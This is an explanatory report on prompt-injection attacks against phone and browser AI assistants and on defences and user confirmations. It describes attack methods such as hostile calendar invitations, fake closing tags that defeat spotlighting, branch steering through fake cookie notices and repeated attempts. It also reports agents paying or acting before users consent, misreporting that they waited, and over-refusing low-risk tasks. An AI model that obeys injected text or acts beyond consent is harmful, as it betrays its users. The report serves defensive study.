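- The faint text requires a malicious app with permission to draw over other apps. People who install apps only from a carefully checked store are less likely to have one.
- Several of the attacks exploit the debugging connection between the phone and the computer, which Gemini's screen automation doesn't need.
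- Gemini operates apps in a virtual phone, so it may never see a layer that a malicious app draws over the main screen.
- iOS doesn't give apps a comparable way to draw over each other.

Zhang and colleagues say that phone makers' own assistants and iPhones need separate study. The gap between what people and models can see is more likely to matter elsewhere. If Gemini can read something that its user can't, the user could watch the live view carefully and still not know why Gemini changed its plan.

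*MIRAGE* (May 2026) makes assumptions that fit screen automation better. Its attackers control only the parts of a screen where ordinary users can write, and they don't need a malicious app. In a food delivery app, those parts could include a restaurant review or a message from a driver. The study tested five agents in ten apps, with 11 goals for the attacker.

How natural the hostile text looked made almost no difference to whether the attack worked. The correlation was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A filter that checked only for out-of-place text would therefore be a poor defence. Success depended more on what the attacker wanted the agent to do than on which model the agent used, so switching models may help less than limiting what the agent can do.

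### No public tests of the newest assistants

Since the release of Siri AI and Gemini's screen automation, no one appears to have published a test of either against hostile text. Google warns about injections during screen automation but gives no success rate. The successful attacks on Gemini came before screen automation and targeted earlier versions of its models and defences, so their results can't be assumed to apply now.

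A useful test would count each stage of an attack separately. Researchers could send 100 hostile invitations to phones running Siri AI and record how many reached the model, how many changed its plan, how many led iOS to ask for confirmation and how many ended in an unwanted action. If only the last number were published, readers couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the invitations or a confirmation request had stopped the unwanted actions. The second result would be less reassuring because it would depend on users reading the request.

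### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best evidence of what attackers are trying comes from the public web. For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, but many of the matches were articles about prompt injection. It then used Gemini to check whether each phrase was part of the page's normal content, and people reviewed the results.

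Most of the real injections had aims other than theft. Some were pranks meant to change the tone of AI systems. Others were meant to add context to summaries, promote a business over its rivals or keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

A smaller group of injections was malicious. A few tried to steal data, and others told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion example it published was unlikely to succeed, and most of the malicious injections seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

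Google found that the number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the totals, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Its search also looked for known phrases, so it would have missed attacks worded differently.

The security company Forcepoint ran its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some people are using shared tools and not just experimenting alone.

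These searches provide little evidence about messages and invitations, because Common Crawl doesn't contain private mail, calendars or chats and leaves out most social media. Google and Apple are better placed to look for attacks on their own assistants, but neither has published a count of hostile invitations or messages.

The lack of known victims is some reassurance, since a large campaign against phone owners would probably have left traces. Small attacks would be harder to spot. Someone who finds an appointment missing may assume that they deleted it themselves or that the assistant misheard them. The invitation that caused the deletion could look like ordinary spam, so the user might delete the only evidence without realising it.

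Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It says injections used to be difficult to carry out, and even a hijacked assistant often couldn't complete a harmful action reliably. Assistants are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

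## Which defences do not depend on the user's attention?

Without relying on the user to notice anything, software can remove private data before a model sees it, keep an assistant out of most apps, or block an action outright. Apple and Google combine such rules with measures that only make an attack less likely to work, such as training the model on past attacks. Researchers have built stronger designs in which a stranger's text can't determine what the assistant does. But assistants built this way complete fewer tasks, and no phone maker has said that its assistant uses such a design.

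### Fixed rules and better odds

A deterministic defence is a rule that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. If a shop's app rejects every order above $50, a hidden instruction to buy $500 of tea fails every time. A probabilistic defence only makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, a model that has learned to ignore instructions in emails may still follow one in a hundred.

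Apple tells developers to start with deterministic defences because their guarantees are easier to audit and reason about. A reviewer can read the rule about orders and work out every case in which it applies, but developers have to test a model, and tests cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Apple still recommends adding probabilistic defences, partly because some models may follow them more reliably than others. Apple's engineers said in a question session for developers that Siri AI uses both kinds.

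A deterministic rule can still have gaps. The $50 limit would allow ten orders of $40. A confirmation is also deterministic, since the action waits for an answer, but the answer depends on the user.

### Two hooks in a tea app

Apple's engineers demonstrate both kinds of defence in an example assistant for the tea app. The assistant can order tea, post to a public feed and read other people's posts there. Apple lets developers attach code, called a hook, at fixed points in the assistant's loop.

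One hook, historyTransform, runs each time before the model receives the conversation. In Apple's example, it puts tags around any text from the public feed to mark it as untrusted, a technique called *spotlighting*. The software adds the tags every time, but the model may still follow instructions inside them. Apple warns that an attacker can write an injection that cancels the effect. For example, a post might include a fake closing tag so that the rest of it seems to come from a trusted source.

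The same hook can instead redact text, replacing sensitive details with a placeholder. An injection can't leak an address that the model never received. Apple suggests redacting personal details from the user's past orders. Redaction protects only the details that the code recognises, and it can interfere with legitimate requests. If the code removes the user's address, the model can't put it in a party invitation.

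Both kinds of change last for only one pass through the model, so the hook has to make them again before the next pass. Otherwise, the model will receive the original text.

Apple's other hook, onToolCall, runs after the model has chosen a function and before the function's code starts. In the example, if the model chose orderTeaTool, the app asks the user, and the hook produces an error that stops the order unless the user agrees. Any other function runs immediately, including the one that posts to the public feed, which the engineers warn could leak secrets. A developer who copied the sample would need to add a rule for posting.

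The hook can work without involving the user. A developer could make it block every order once the conversation contains text from the feed, and then no hostile post could lead to a purchase. But it would also block a user's order for tea that a friend had just recommended there.

### Google's layers around Gemini

In June 2025, Google described the defences it had built for Gemini in the Gemini app and in services such as Gmail and Docs. Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise a stranger's email, and the email contains hidden instructions to delete Saturday's appointments and send private details to a website.

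Classifiers first filter out email text that looks like an attack. Google trains them on a catalogue of known attacks, including some that it pays outside researchers to report. The classifiers work best on text that resembles an attack in the catalogue. SafeBreach's notification attacks worked until Google improved its classifier in November 2025.

Google also surrounds the content with instructions reminding the model to carry out the user's task and ignore any commands in the email, in case hostile text gets through. The Hacker News (2025) describes this as a form of spotlighting, and it has the same weakness.

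Google has also trained Gemini on examples of attacks. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), described an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. The training helps wherever Gemini reads untrusted content, even where nobody has written a rule, but it can't guarantee that Gemini will resist a new attack.

Even if an attacker tricks the model into trying to send out the private details, Gemini blocks some routes. It doesn't display images from outside web addresses, which closes the route that the EchoLeak attack used against Microsoft, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. An attacker's new address may not be flagged yet, though, and data can leave by other routes. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw, since fixed, in which the protections for links and images didn't cover the tool Gemini used to open web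 pages.

Deleting the appointments may bring up a confirmation. If one of the defences blocks something, Gemini shows the user a notice with a link to an explanation. The notice may help people recognise similar attacks, but users won't see one for an attack that Google fails to detect.

By April 2026, Google had added more detail about its fixed rules. Gavish mentions policies on "tool chaining", meaning which functions Gemini may use one after another. Google doesn't list these policies, but such a policy could stop Gemini from opening a web address straight after reading an email. Engineers can change these rules in a central system much faster than they can retrain a model. When somebody reports a new attack, Google can use that system to block text that matches a certain pattern while it prepares a broader fix.

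An attacker can get around a pattern by rewording the attack, so Google also generates variations of each new attack. It uses some to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. It measures a defence by running simulated attacks with the defence on and then off. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful but doesn't give the success rate before or after.

Another fixed limit on screen automation is that Gemini can work only in apps the user has allowed. If the user has allowed only a food app, malicious instructions in a restaurant review can't send Gemini into a banking app. They could still lead Gemini to change the order or delivery address, because both are inside the food app.

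### A planner that never reads the email

Most of these defences let the model read a stranger's text and then try to limit the damage. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Google DeepMind researchers, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose the user asks an assistant to send Sam the restaurant address from Priya's latest email. With CaMeL, the assistant would go through these steps:

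1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available functions, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends it to Sam.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model, which can't call any functions, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The software stores the address with a label that records where it came from.
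5. Before sending the message, the software checks the label against its security rules. One rule might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, the assistant won't do it, because the program has no such step. The injection may still fool the second model, but *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that it can then change only the value this model returns. Sam might therefore receive the wrong address. In Apple's terms, the fixed program prevents action poisoning, while the security rules have to deal with data poisoning.

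### What CaMeL costs in unfinished tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which a central agent gives work to specialised ones, such as email and calendar agents. The tests covered 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Using CaMeL in every agent cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 24.6 to 0.4 per cent.

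In all the remaining attacks, one agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another agent, whose planning model then treated the text as a genuine request. In Nassi and colleagues' tests, hostile calendar invitations got past Gemini's internal barriers in a similar way. To stop the remaining attacks, Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents send instructions and data separately. No attack succeeded against this version, called multi-CaMeL.

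CaMeL's protection also lowered the share of tasks completed, by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better models may make the design more practical. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to write the full program before it received any data. An ordinary assistant can add a step when a search result shows that one is needed, but CaMeL can take only the steps already in its program. This would be a serious limitation on a phone, where a user might say "Do what Priya asks in her email". The planner can't write a program for that request without reading the email, and CaMeL is designed to prevent the contents of an email from determining which actions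 the assistant takes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any security rules on data. Adding rules reduces the number of tasks completed. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many tasks in a banking test with its rules on as with them off.

They also found ways for secrets to leak without CaMeL labelling them. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is below some amount. If the balance is higher, the variable stays the same and CaMeL never labels it as secret. But its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, and a later step could send it to an attacker. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its label tracking correct with a computer-checked proof. In the same banking test, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and attacks succeeded in only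 two of 1,296 runs.

### The same idea on a screen

CaMeL suits declared functions such as App Intents and AppFunctions better than screen automation. A planner can write "send this message to Sam" in advance, but it can't predict where the Send button will be or whether a pop-up will cover it.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt the design to agents that operate a desktop computer. Their planner writes instructions for every situation it expects, such as a cookie notice or a login page, before any model has read the screen. A separate model then reads the screen, and its answers determine which prepared instructions the software follows. The plans averaged about 41 function calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches in an earlier test with declared functions. The system kept up to 57 per cent of leading models'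 performance on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks.

An attacker couldn't add a new instruction to the plan but could still trick the agent into following the wrong part of it. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In one attack, an advert contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advert and went to the attacker's website.

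Foerster and colleagues conclude that defences against branch steering will have to be probabilistic, because a click has no label that a fixed rule could check.

### Chrome's safeguards and what Android shares with them

Google's auto browse feature lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites in Chrome. Its safeguards matter for phones because Google says it is building similar ones into Android. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the design. The planning model reads web pages, and Google accepts that this makes it vulnerable to injected instructions, so Google surrounds it with several checks.

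A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, approves or rejects each action the planner proposes. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so instructions on the page can't reach it directly. If the user has asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes emailing a stranger, the critic should reject the action. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user. The defence is still probabilistic, because the critic is a model. The critic also has less information than the planner. If a hostile page steers the planner towards an overpriced T-shirt, the critic may approve adding it to the cart because the action appears to match the user's request.

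Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use during a task. Google's design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome hides from the model any part of a page, such as an advert, that comes from a site on neither list. A hostile customer review would probably still reach the model, because it usually comes from the shop's own site. Chrome enforces the lists, but a version of the critic helps decide which sites to add. Google first built a simpler version of this design that tracked only the second list.

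Other checks are fixed rules. Chrome restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it hard to send out private data inside an address. It also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site on Google's list, or signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". A classifier also checks each page for injections, though Parker acknowledges it can't catch everything.

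It is unclear how much of this exists on Android. In its May 2026 statement, Google said it was building new safeguards against prompt injection, "similar to the protections already found in Chrome's auto browse feature". It gave no technical details, such as whether Android has a critic or hides adverts from the model. The limit on which apps Gemini can use resembles Chrome's limit on websites. But Chrome can identify which site supplied each part of a page, while an app's screen can mix the developer's buttons with strangers' messages, and Gemini may have no reliable way to tell them apart.

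Chrome's critic is also the closest to CaMeL of any product feature from the three phone makers. Berschadski (2026) says in *Future Mode Part 2* that CaMeL partly inspired it. The main difference is that CaMeL's planner never reads untrusted text, while Chrome's planner does and has its decisions checked by a second model. Apple, Google and Samsung haven't described a phone assistant that works like CaMeL.

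### How often attacks still succeed

The clearest figures comparing results with and without defences come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic tested its models as browser agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at an attack in each. It ran the tests first without its added safeguards and then with its strongest set, which checks both the text the model reads and the actions it proposes.

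| Model | Successful attempts without added safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that an attack has to get past both checks. If each check missed one attack in ten and their errors were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get through. In practice, an attack that gets past one check may be more likely to get past the other.

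The zeros don't prove that the agents are immune. Even with no successes in 110 scenarios, an attack could plausibly work in up to 2.7 per cent of similar scenarios. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the models in the table. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that defences generally do worse against attackers who study them and adapt.

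Repeated attempts also help attackers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a test by the security company Gray Swan. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded, but an attacker who could try 15 times succeeded in 20 per cent of cases. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.2 and 2 per cent. A stranger can send 15 calendar invitations almost as easily as one. An attacker can also send one message to many people. If a message worked on one assistant in 500 and a million assistants read it, it would take control of about 2,000 of them.

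Gemini did worse than its rivals in two public comparisons. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models without the user noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), researchers refined attacks against GPT-5.1 and then tried them on other models. The attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 35.9 per cent against GPT-5.4.

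Both comparisons tested models in the researchers' own environments, so they don't show how well Gemini's app resists the same attacks with Google's link removal and other defences in place. Google could answer this from its own tests, but VentureBeat compared what AI companies disclose and found that Google had published no success rate for injections against its recent Gemini models, only a general claim that they had become more resistant.

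## Does asking the user prevent mistakes and attacks?

Asking the user stops some harmful actions, but people approve many others. When Anthropic showed paid testers a dangerous command, about one in seven refused it. People supervising a simulated everyday assistant did better, refusing about six in ten of the actions they hadn't requested. Models also still go ahead with some actions they should have checked with the user first.

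### Can a model tell which actions need a question?

Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, studied this question for phones in *From Interaction to Impact* (2024). With 12 experts in AI safety and related fields, they drew up ten categories for describing an action's impact, including its effects on the user and on other people, whether the user can reverse it, and how long its effects last.

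The researchers then had 15 people record themselves doing things in apps that they wouldn't want an AI agent to do alone. Annotators sorted 209 of these recordings into three levels:

- **Minimal impact (27 per cent):** the agent can go ahead.
- **Moderate impact (49 per cent):** the agent should ask first or show a summary.
- **Significant impact (24 per cent):** the user should take over.

Five language models had to predict the same levels. The best, a version of GPT-4, was right 58 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "moderate" would have been right 49 per cent of the time. The models often overestimated the impact, which on a phone would mean asking the user unnecessary questions. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant.

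These scores are out of date, but part of the difficulty is in the task itself. Two annotators usually agreed on the overall level but agreed on how reversible an action was only 56 per cent of the time. An order, for example, is easy to cancel just after the user places it but much harder once it ships.

*MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents stop while operating a phone. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the agent to share an image, which is harmless on one simulated phone and shows credit card details on the other. The benchmark counts either refusing or asking for consent as stopping.

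GPT-4o completed 82 per cent of the low-risk tasks but also 60 per cent of the high-risk ones. Phi-4, a smaller model, stopped in 67 per cent of the high-risk tasks but also in 73 per cent of the low-risk ones, so it was of little use. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, had the best balance between completing low-risk tasks and stopping in high-risk ones.

The researchers also showed the models the risky content by itself and asked about it. GPT-4o detected 92 per cent of the risks this way, but stopped in only 36 per cent of the same tasks when operating the phone. A model can evidently recognise a danger when asked about it and still miss it while doing a task.

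That is a reason to have a separate checker judge the assistant's actions. *MobileGrail* (2026) describes a small model that runs on the phone and checks each action before it happens. Its instructions are to treat screen content as evidence, never as permission. *CORA* (2026) gives its checker a list of final taps to block, such as those that confirm a payment, a permanent deletion or a high-risk permission. Scrolling and opening a chat can usually go ahead. Both checkers are models, so they may not catch every harmful action.

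### Newer agents at risky moments

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 risky moments from real sessions in more than 130 Chinese Android apps. In one, the user has asked the agent to download a song, and the app requires a paid subscription first. The safe choice is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to subscribe without asking. An agent may also do neither, for example by tapping somewhere irrelevant.

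Gemini 3.1 Pro made the safe choice 62 per cent of the time and the unsafe choice 10 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 58 and 8 per cent. AutoGLM 9B, a small phone agent, made the unsafe choice in 10 per cent of cases, but it did nothing useful in 72 per cent. A test that counted only harmful outcomes would have rated AutoGLM about as safe as Gemini.

Among agents that did something relevant, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated only weakly (0.24) with making the safe choice. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, but a company can't assume that an agent that gets better at ordering food also gets better at stopping when it should.

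Some models also ask far more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) covers 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated users. The agents asked for confirmation in 78 per cent of cases when the user had asked to review an action first, and in 16 per cent when the user had told them to act. The agents therefore respond to what people say they want, but not reliably. Some agents may not have asked because they failed before they reached the action.

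Of 609 questions the agents asked, 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated, and 23 per cent were unrelated to the task's requirements. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone agents, the best agent asked for 44 per cent of the details that it could have learned only from the user.

Asking the user doesn't prevent a mistake if the agent has already acted. *PhoneHarness* (2026) labels some phone tasks "confirm first" and checks whether the agent acted before the user agreed, because a polite final message can hide that it didn't wait. If the agent asks only at the end, it may already have built on an early mistake. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checks along the way to catch such mistakes sooner, but they saw no point in an agent whose every step they had to approve.

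These studies tested models and experimental agents, not Siri AI or the Gemini app. On an iPhone, ordinary software can make Siri ask the user even when the model would not. Screen automation depends more on the model's judgement.

### Do people read permission requests?

In 2012, Android showed a list of permissions before the user installed an app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed others in a laboratory study. Of 24 people who installed an app on their own phones, four looked at the list, ten knew it existed but didn't look, and ten didn't know it was there.

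Three of the people who ignored the list said they used to read it. They may have stopped because about 90 per cent of apps displayed such a warning, and people respond less to a warning after seeing it many times. This effect is called *habituation*.

People who read the permission list didn't necessarily understand it. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about permissions. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it allowed calls.

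The exact figures don't transfer well to phone assistants, because the old screen asked people to accept a whole list before they had used the app, while an assistant's confirmation asks about one action, usually one the user has just requested. But a vague question from an assistant could mislead people as that heading did.

### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

The largest recent experiment concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, so they do say no to some kinds of question.

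To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the experiment measured. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

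An automatic check by a model blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers had caught six of the 116 it let through, so adding their review would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Anthropic sells the product that uses this check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A computer command is also harder to judge than a phone prompt such as "Send this photo to Sam?". Phone owners may well notice more than 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, but the decline over a session suggests that they could also start to miss more of them if an assistant asks often.

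Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an experiment closer to everyday phone use. In it, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group had to approve or refuse every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The table shows how often these two groups approved the extra actions when the assistant asked.

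| Extra action | Asked about everything | Asked under own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
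| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People who set rules mostly postponed the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the extra actions the assistant asked about. That approval rate isn't entirely representative, because the assistant didn't ask people who had chosen "never", so those who answered were more permissive.

A third group answered questions about only ten actions, all flagged by a model and including all seven extras. They approved 46 per cent of the extras, slightly more than the people who answered 18 questions. The difference may be chance, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show how people habituate over months. Still, asking less often did not make people stricter in this experiment. They may have assumed that the model had already dealt with anything serious.

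The simulation used no real money or data, and most of the extras were conveniences a user might welcome. It is therefore better evidence of how people respond to an overeager assistant than of how they respond to an attack.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied attacks by giving 303 people tasks with agents that the researchers had manipulated. For example, a travel agent inflated one company's price to steer the user towards another. Participants spotted something wrong in 8.6 per cent of cases when they saw a single notice at the start. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20 per cent, and an alert that interrupted the task raised it to 25 per cent. Technical experts did no better than other people.

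These figures are better evidence about warnings than about confirmations on a phone, because most participants weren't deciding whether to approve one specific action and all of them used computers. The interrupting alert also appeared only when the agent produced suspicious output, which a real phone would first have to detect.

Asking too many questions can also lead people to turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval request hadn't made clear what the command would do. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers don't show how common these problems are.

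### What should the question show?

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of asking the user. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so a short question gives the user no reason to object.

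The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and randomly showed them requests, half of them harmful, in one of four forms.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
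| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People refused more harmful requests when they had more information, although they also refused a few more legitimate ones. The summary's advantage over the log is less certain. The estimated difference ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals with the summary to 4 points more.

Phone owners would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were harmful. Owners also wouldn't spend about half a minute on each question, which would add up to 11 minutes a day at 20 questions a day.

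A phone could apply the same idea in a shorter prompt, such as "Send this invitation to 12 people? It includes your home address." But ordinary software, rather than the assistant's model, would need to track where the text came from, because an attacker who controlled the model could make it leave the address out of a summary it wrote.

### When do more questions make things worse?

Suppose an assistant asks the user to approve N actions, a share q of them are harmful, and the user has a chance r of noticing and refusing each harmful one. The user then approves N × q × (1 − r) harmful actions on average.

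In an invented example, an assistant performs 7,300 actions a year, ten of them harmful. If it asks about every action, its tired user notices one of the ten harmful requests. If it asks about only the 730 riskiest actions, which include eight of the harmful ones, its user notices four of those eight.

| | Asks about everything | Asks about the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year (N) | 7,300 | 730 |
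| Harmful share (q) | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| Chance of noticing (r) | 10% | 50% |
| Harmful actions approved | 9 | 4 |
| Harmful actions never asked about | 0 | 2 |
| Total harmful actions | 9 | 6 |

The selective assistant does less harm even though it misses two dangerous actions. The user who answers 20 questions a day would have to notice 40 per cent of the dangerous actions to keep harm that low.

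The result depends on how much attention falls when users are asked more often. If both users noticed 60 per cent of the harmful actions they were asked about, asking about everything would be better, with an average of 4 harmful actions going ahead instead of 5.2. If the user asked about everything noticed 5 per cent and the other noticed 17 per cent, as testers did late and early in Anthropic's sessions, the averages would be 9.5 and 8.6. Asking less would then help only a little, and both users would need protection that doesn't depend on their attention.

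The formula also treats every harmful request as equally easy to notice, although data poisoning is harder to spot than an action the user never asked for.

Asking takes the user's time even when nothing is wrong. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At 20 questions a day, that adds up to about 16 hours a year.

### Six ways of asking

| Form | What it does well | Main weakness |
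|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Needs neither hands nor sight | The user may misunderstand what they are agreeing to |
| Tap on a short question | Holds the action until somebody responds | Gives the user little to check |
| Preview of recipient and text | Can reveal a wrong name or changed wording | The user may skim it |
| Face scan or fingerprint | Shows that the owner is present | The owner can still approve the wrong action |
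| Hand-off | Shows the app's own page before the user acts | Takes more work, and an earlier mistake may still be there |
| Undo | Takes no time when nothing is wrong | The user must notice the problem in time |

**Spoken confirmation.** A spoken "yes" is most useful after the assistant has repeated the details. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats reading back codes, dates and amounts as standard practice. Reading them back can catch mistakes that a written transcript hides, because speech recognition may turn different sounds into the same text. But a bare "yes" can be dangerous. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the assistant counted the user's answer to a harmless question as consent to something else. Having the user state the action, such as "send it to Sam", would be safer but slower.

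How well a user can judge an action before tapping to approve it depends on what the screen shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval requests in current agents show a single line with the raw command. A message preview gives the user much more to check, provided it shows exactly what the phone will send. If anything changes after the user agrees, the phone should ask again.

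**Biometric checks.** A face scan shows who is using the phone and may also make them pause. But people scan their faces to unlock their phones many times a day, so they could come to do it without thinking.

**Undo** works well for screen brightness but badly for private data, because the recipient can't forget what they have read. Zhang and colleagues give the example of messaging apps that let the sender retract a message for only about two minutes. Undo also can't help a user who doesn't know that anything is wrong. They describe someone who tries to turn off a garden's watering system by phone and learns that the command failed only when the water bill arrives.

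Phone assistants could ask fewer questions when actions can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. If an app keeps deleted photos for 30 days, the assistant could delete a photo without asking and ask only before permanent deletions.

### Drivers and people who can't see the screen

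A driver shouldn't study a preview or complete a checkout, so the assistant can't use most of the stronger forms of asking in a car. Reading the message back works for a short text such as "I'll be ten minutes late", but less well for a long email, because the driver has to remember the beginning while watching the road. For anything long or costly, the assistant could save a draft and ask again after the drive.

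Blind people can use a screen reader, which speaks the contents of the screen. A preview works for them if the phone presents the recipient and the text in a sensible order. A hand-off works only if the app's own page is accessible, and some apps have buttons without spoken labels. Being able to watch Gemini tap through an app doesn't protect someone who can't see the screen.

An assistant that reads the details aloud on a train could also reveal a medical appointment to other passengers, so users need a private alternative, such as headphones or a braille display. People who can't speak clearly need a way to answer without their voice.

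None of the attention experiments described here was designed to test drivers or screen reader users, so their figures can't show how many harmful actions a spoken question would stop.

### Who is to blame after a "yes"?

Confirmations may protect companies better than they protect users. In Yan's group with rules, 148 extra actions went through, and a person had approved 133 of them just before. A company's log would therefore record consent for about nine in ten of these actions. Participants felt highly in control in all three groups, including the one where the most extra actions went through.

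Users usually know the least about the request they are asked to approve. They see a line or two and spend a few seconds on it, while the company can find out what text the model read and how often its questions fail to stop mistakes or attacks. Google already holds users responsible for mistakes in screen automation. If a company knows that most people will approve a harmful request, asking shifts blame to users more than it prevents harm.

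The best argument for confirmations is that, like other fixed rules, they are easier to audit than a model's judgement. An auditor can test whether a payment ever goes through without the user's confirmation, and can check a record of what the user saw and when they agreed. Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's permission questions with an automatic check, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

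But an audit of this kind can prove only that somebody agreed. It can't show whether the question gave them a fair chance to refuse. Phone makers could also measure that by showing volunteers requests with deliberate errors, such as a wrong recipient or a doubled order, and publishing how many people noticed. If nearly everyone approved a bad request, it would be hard to blame an individual user for doing the same.

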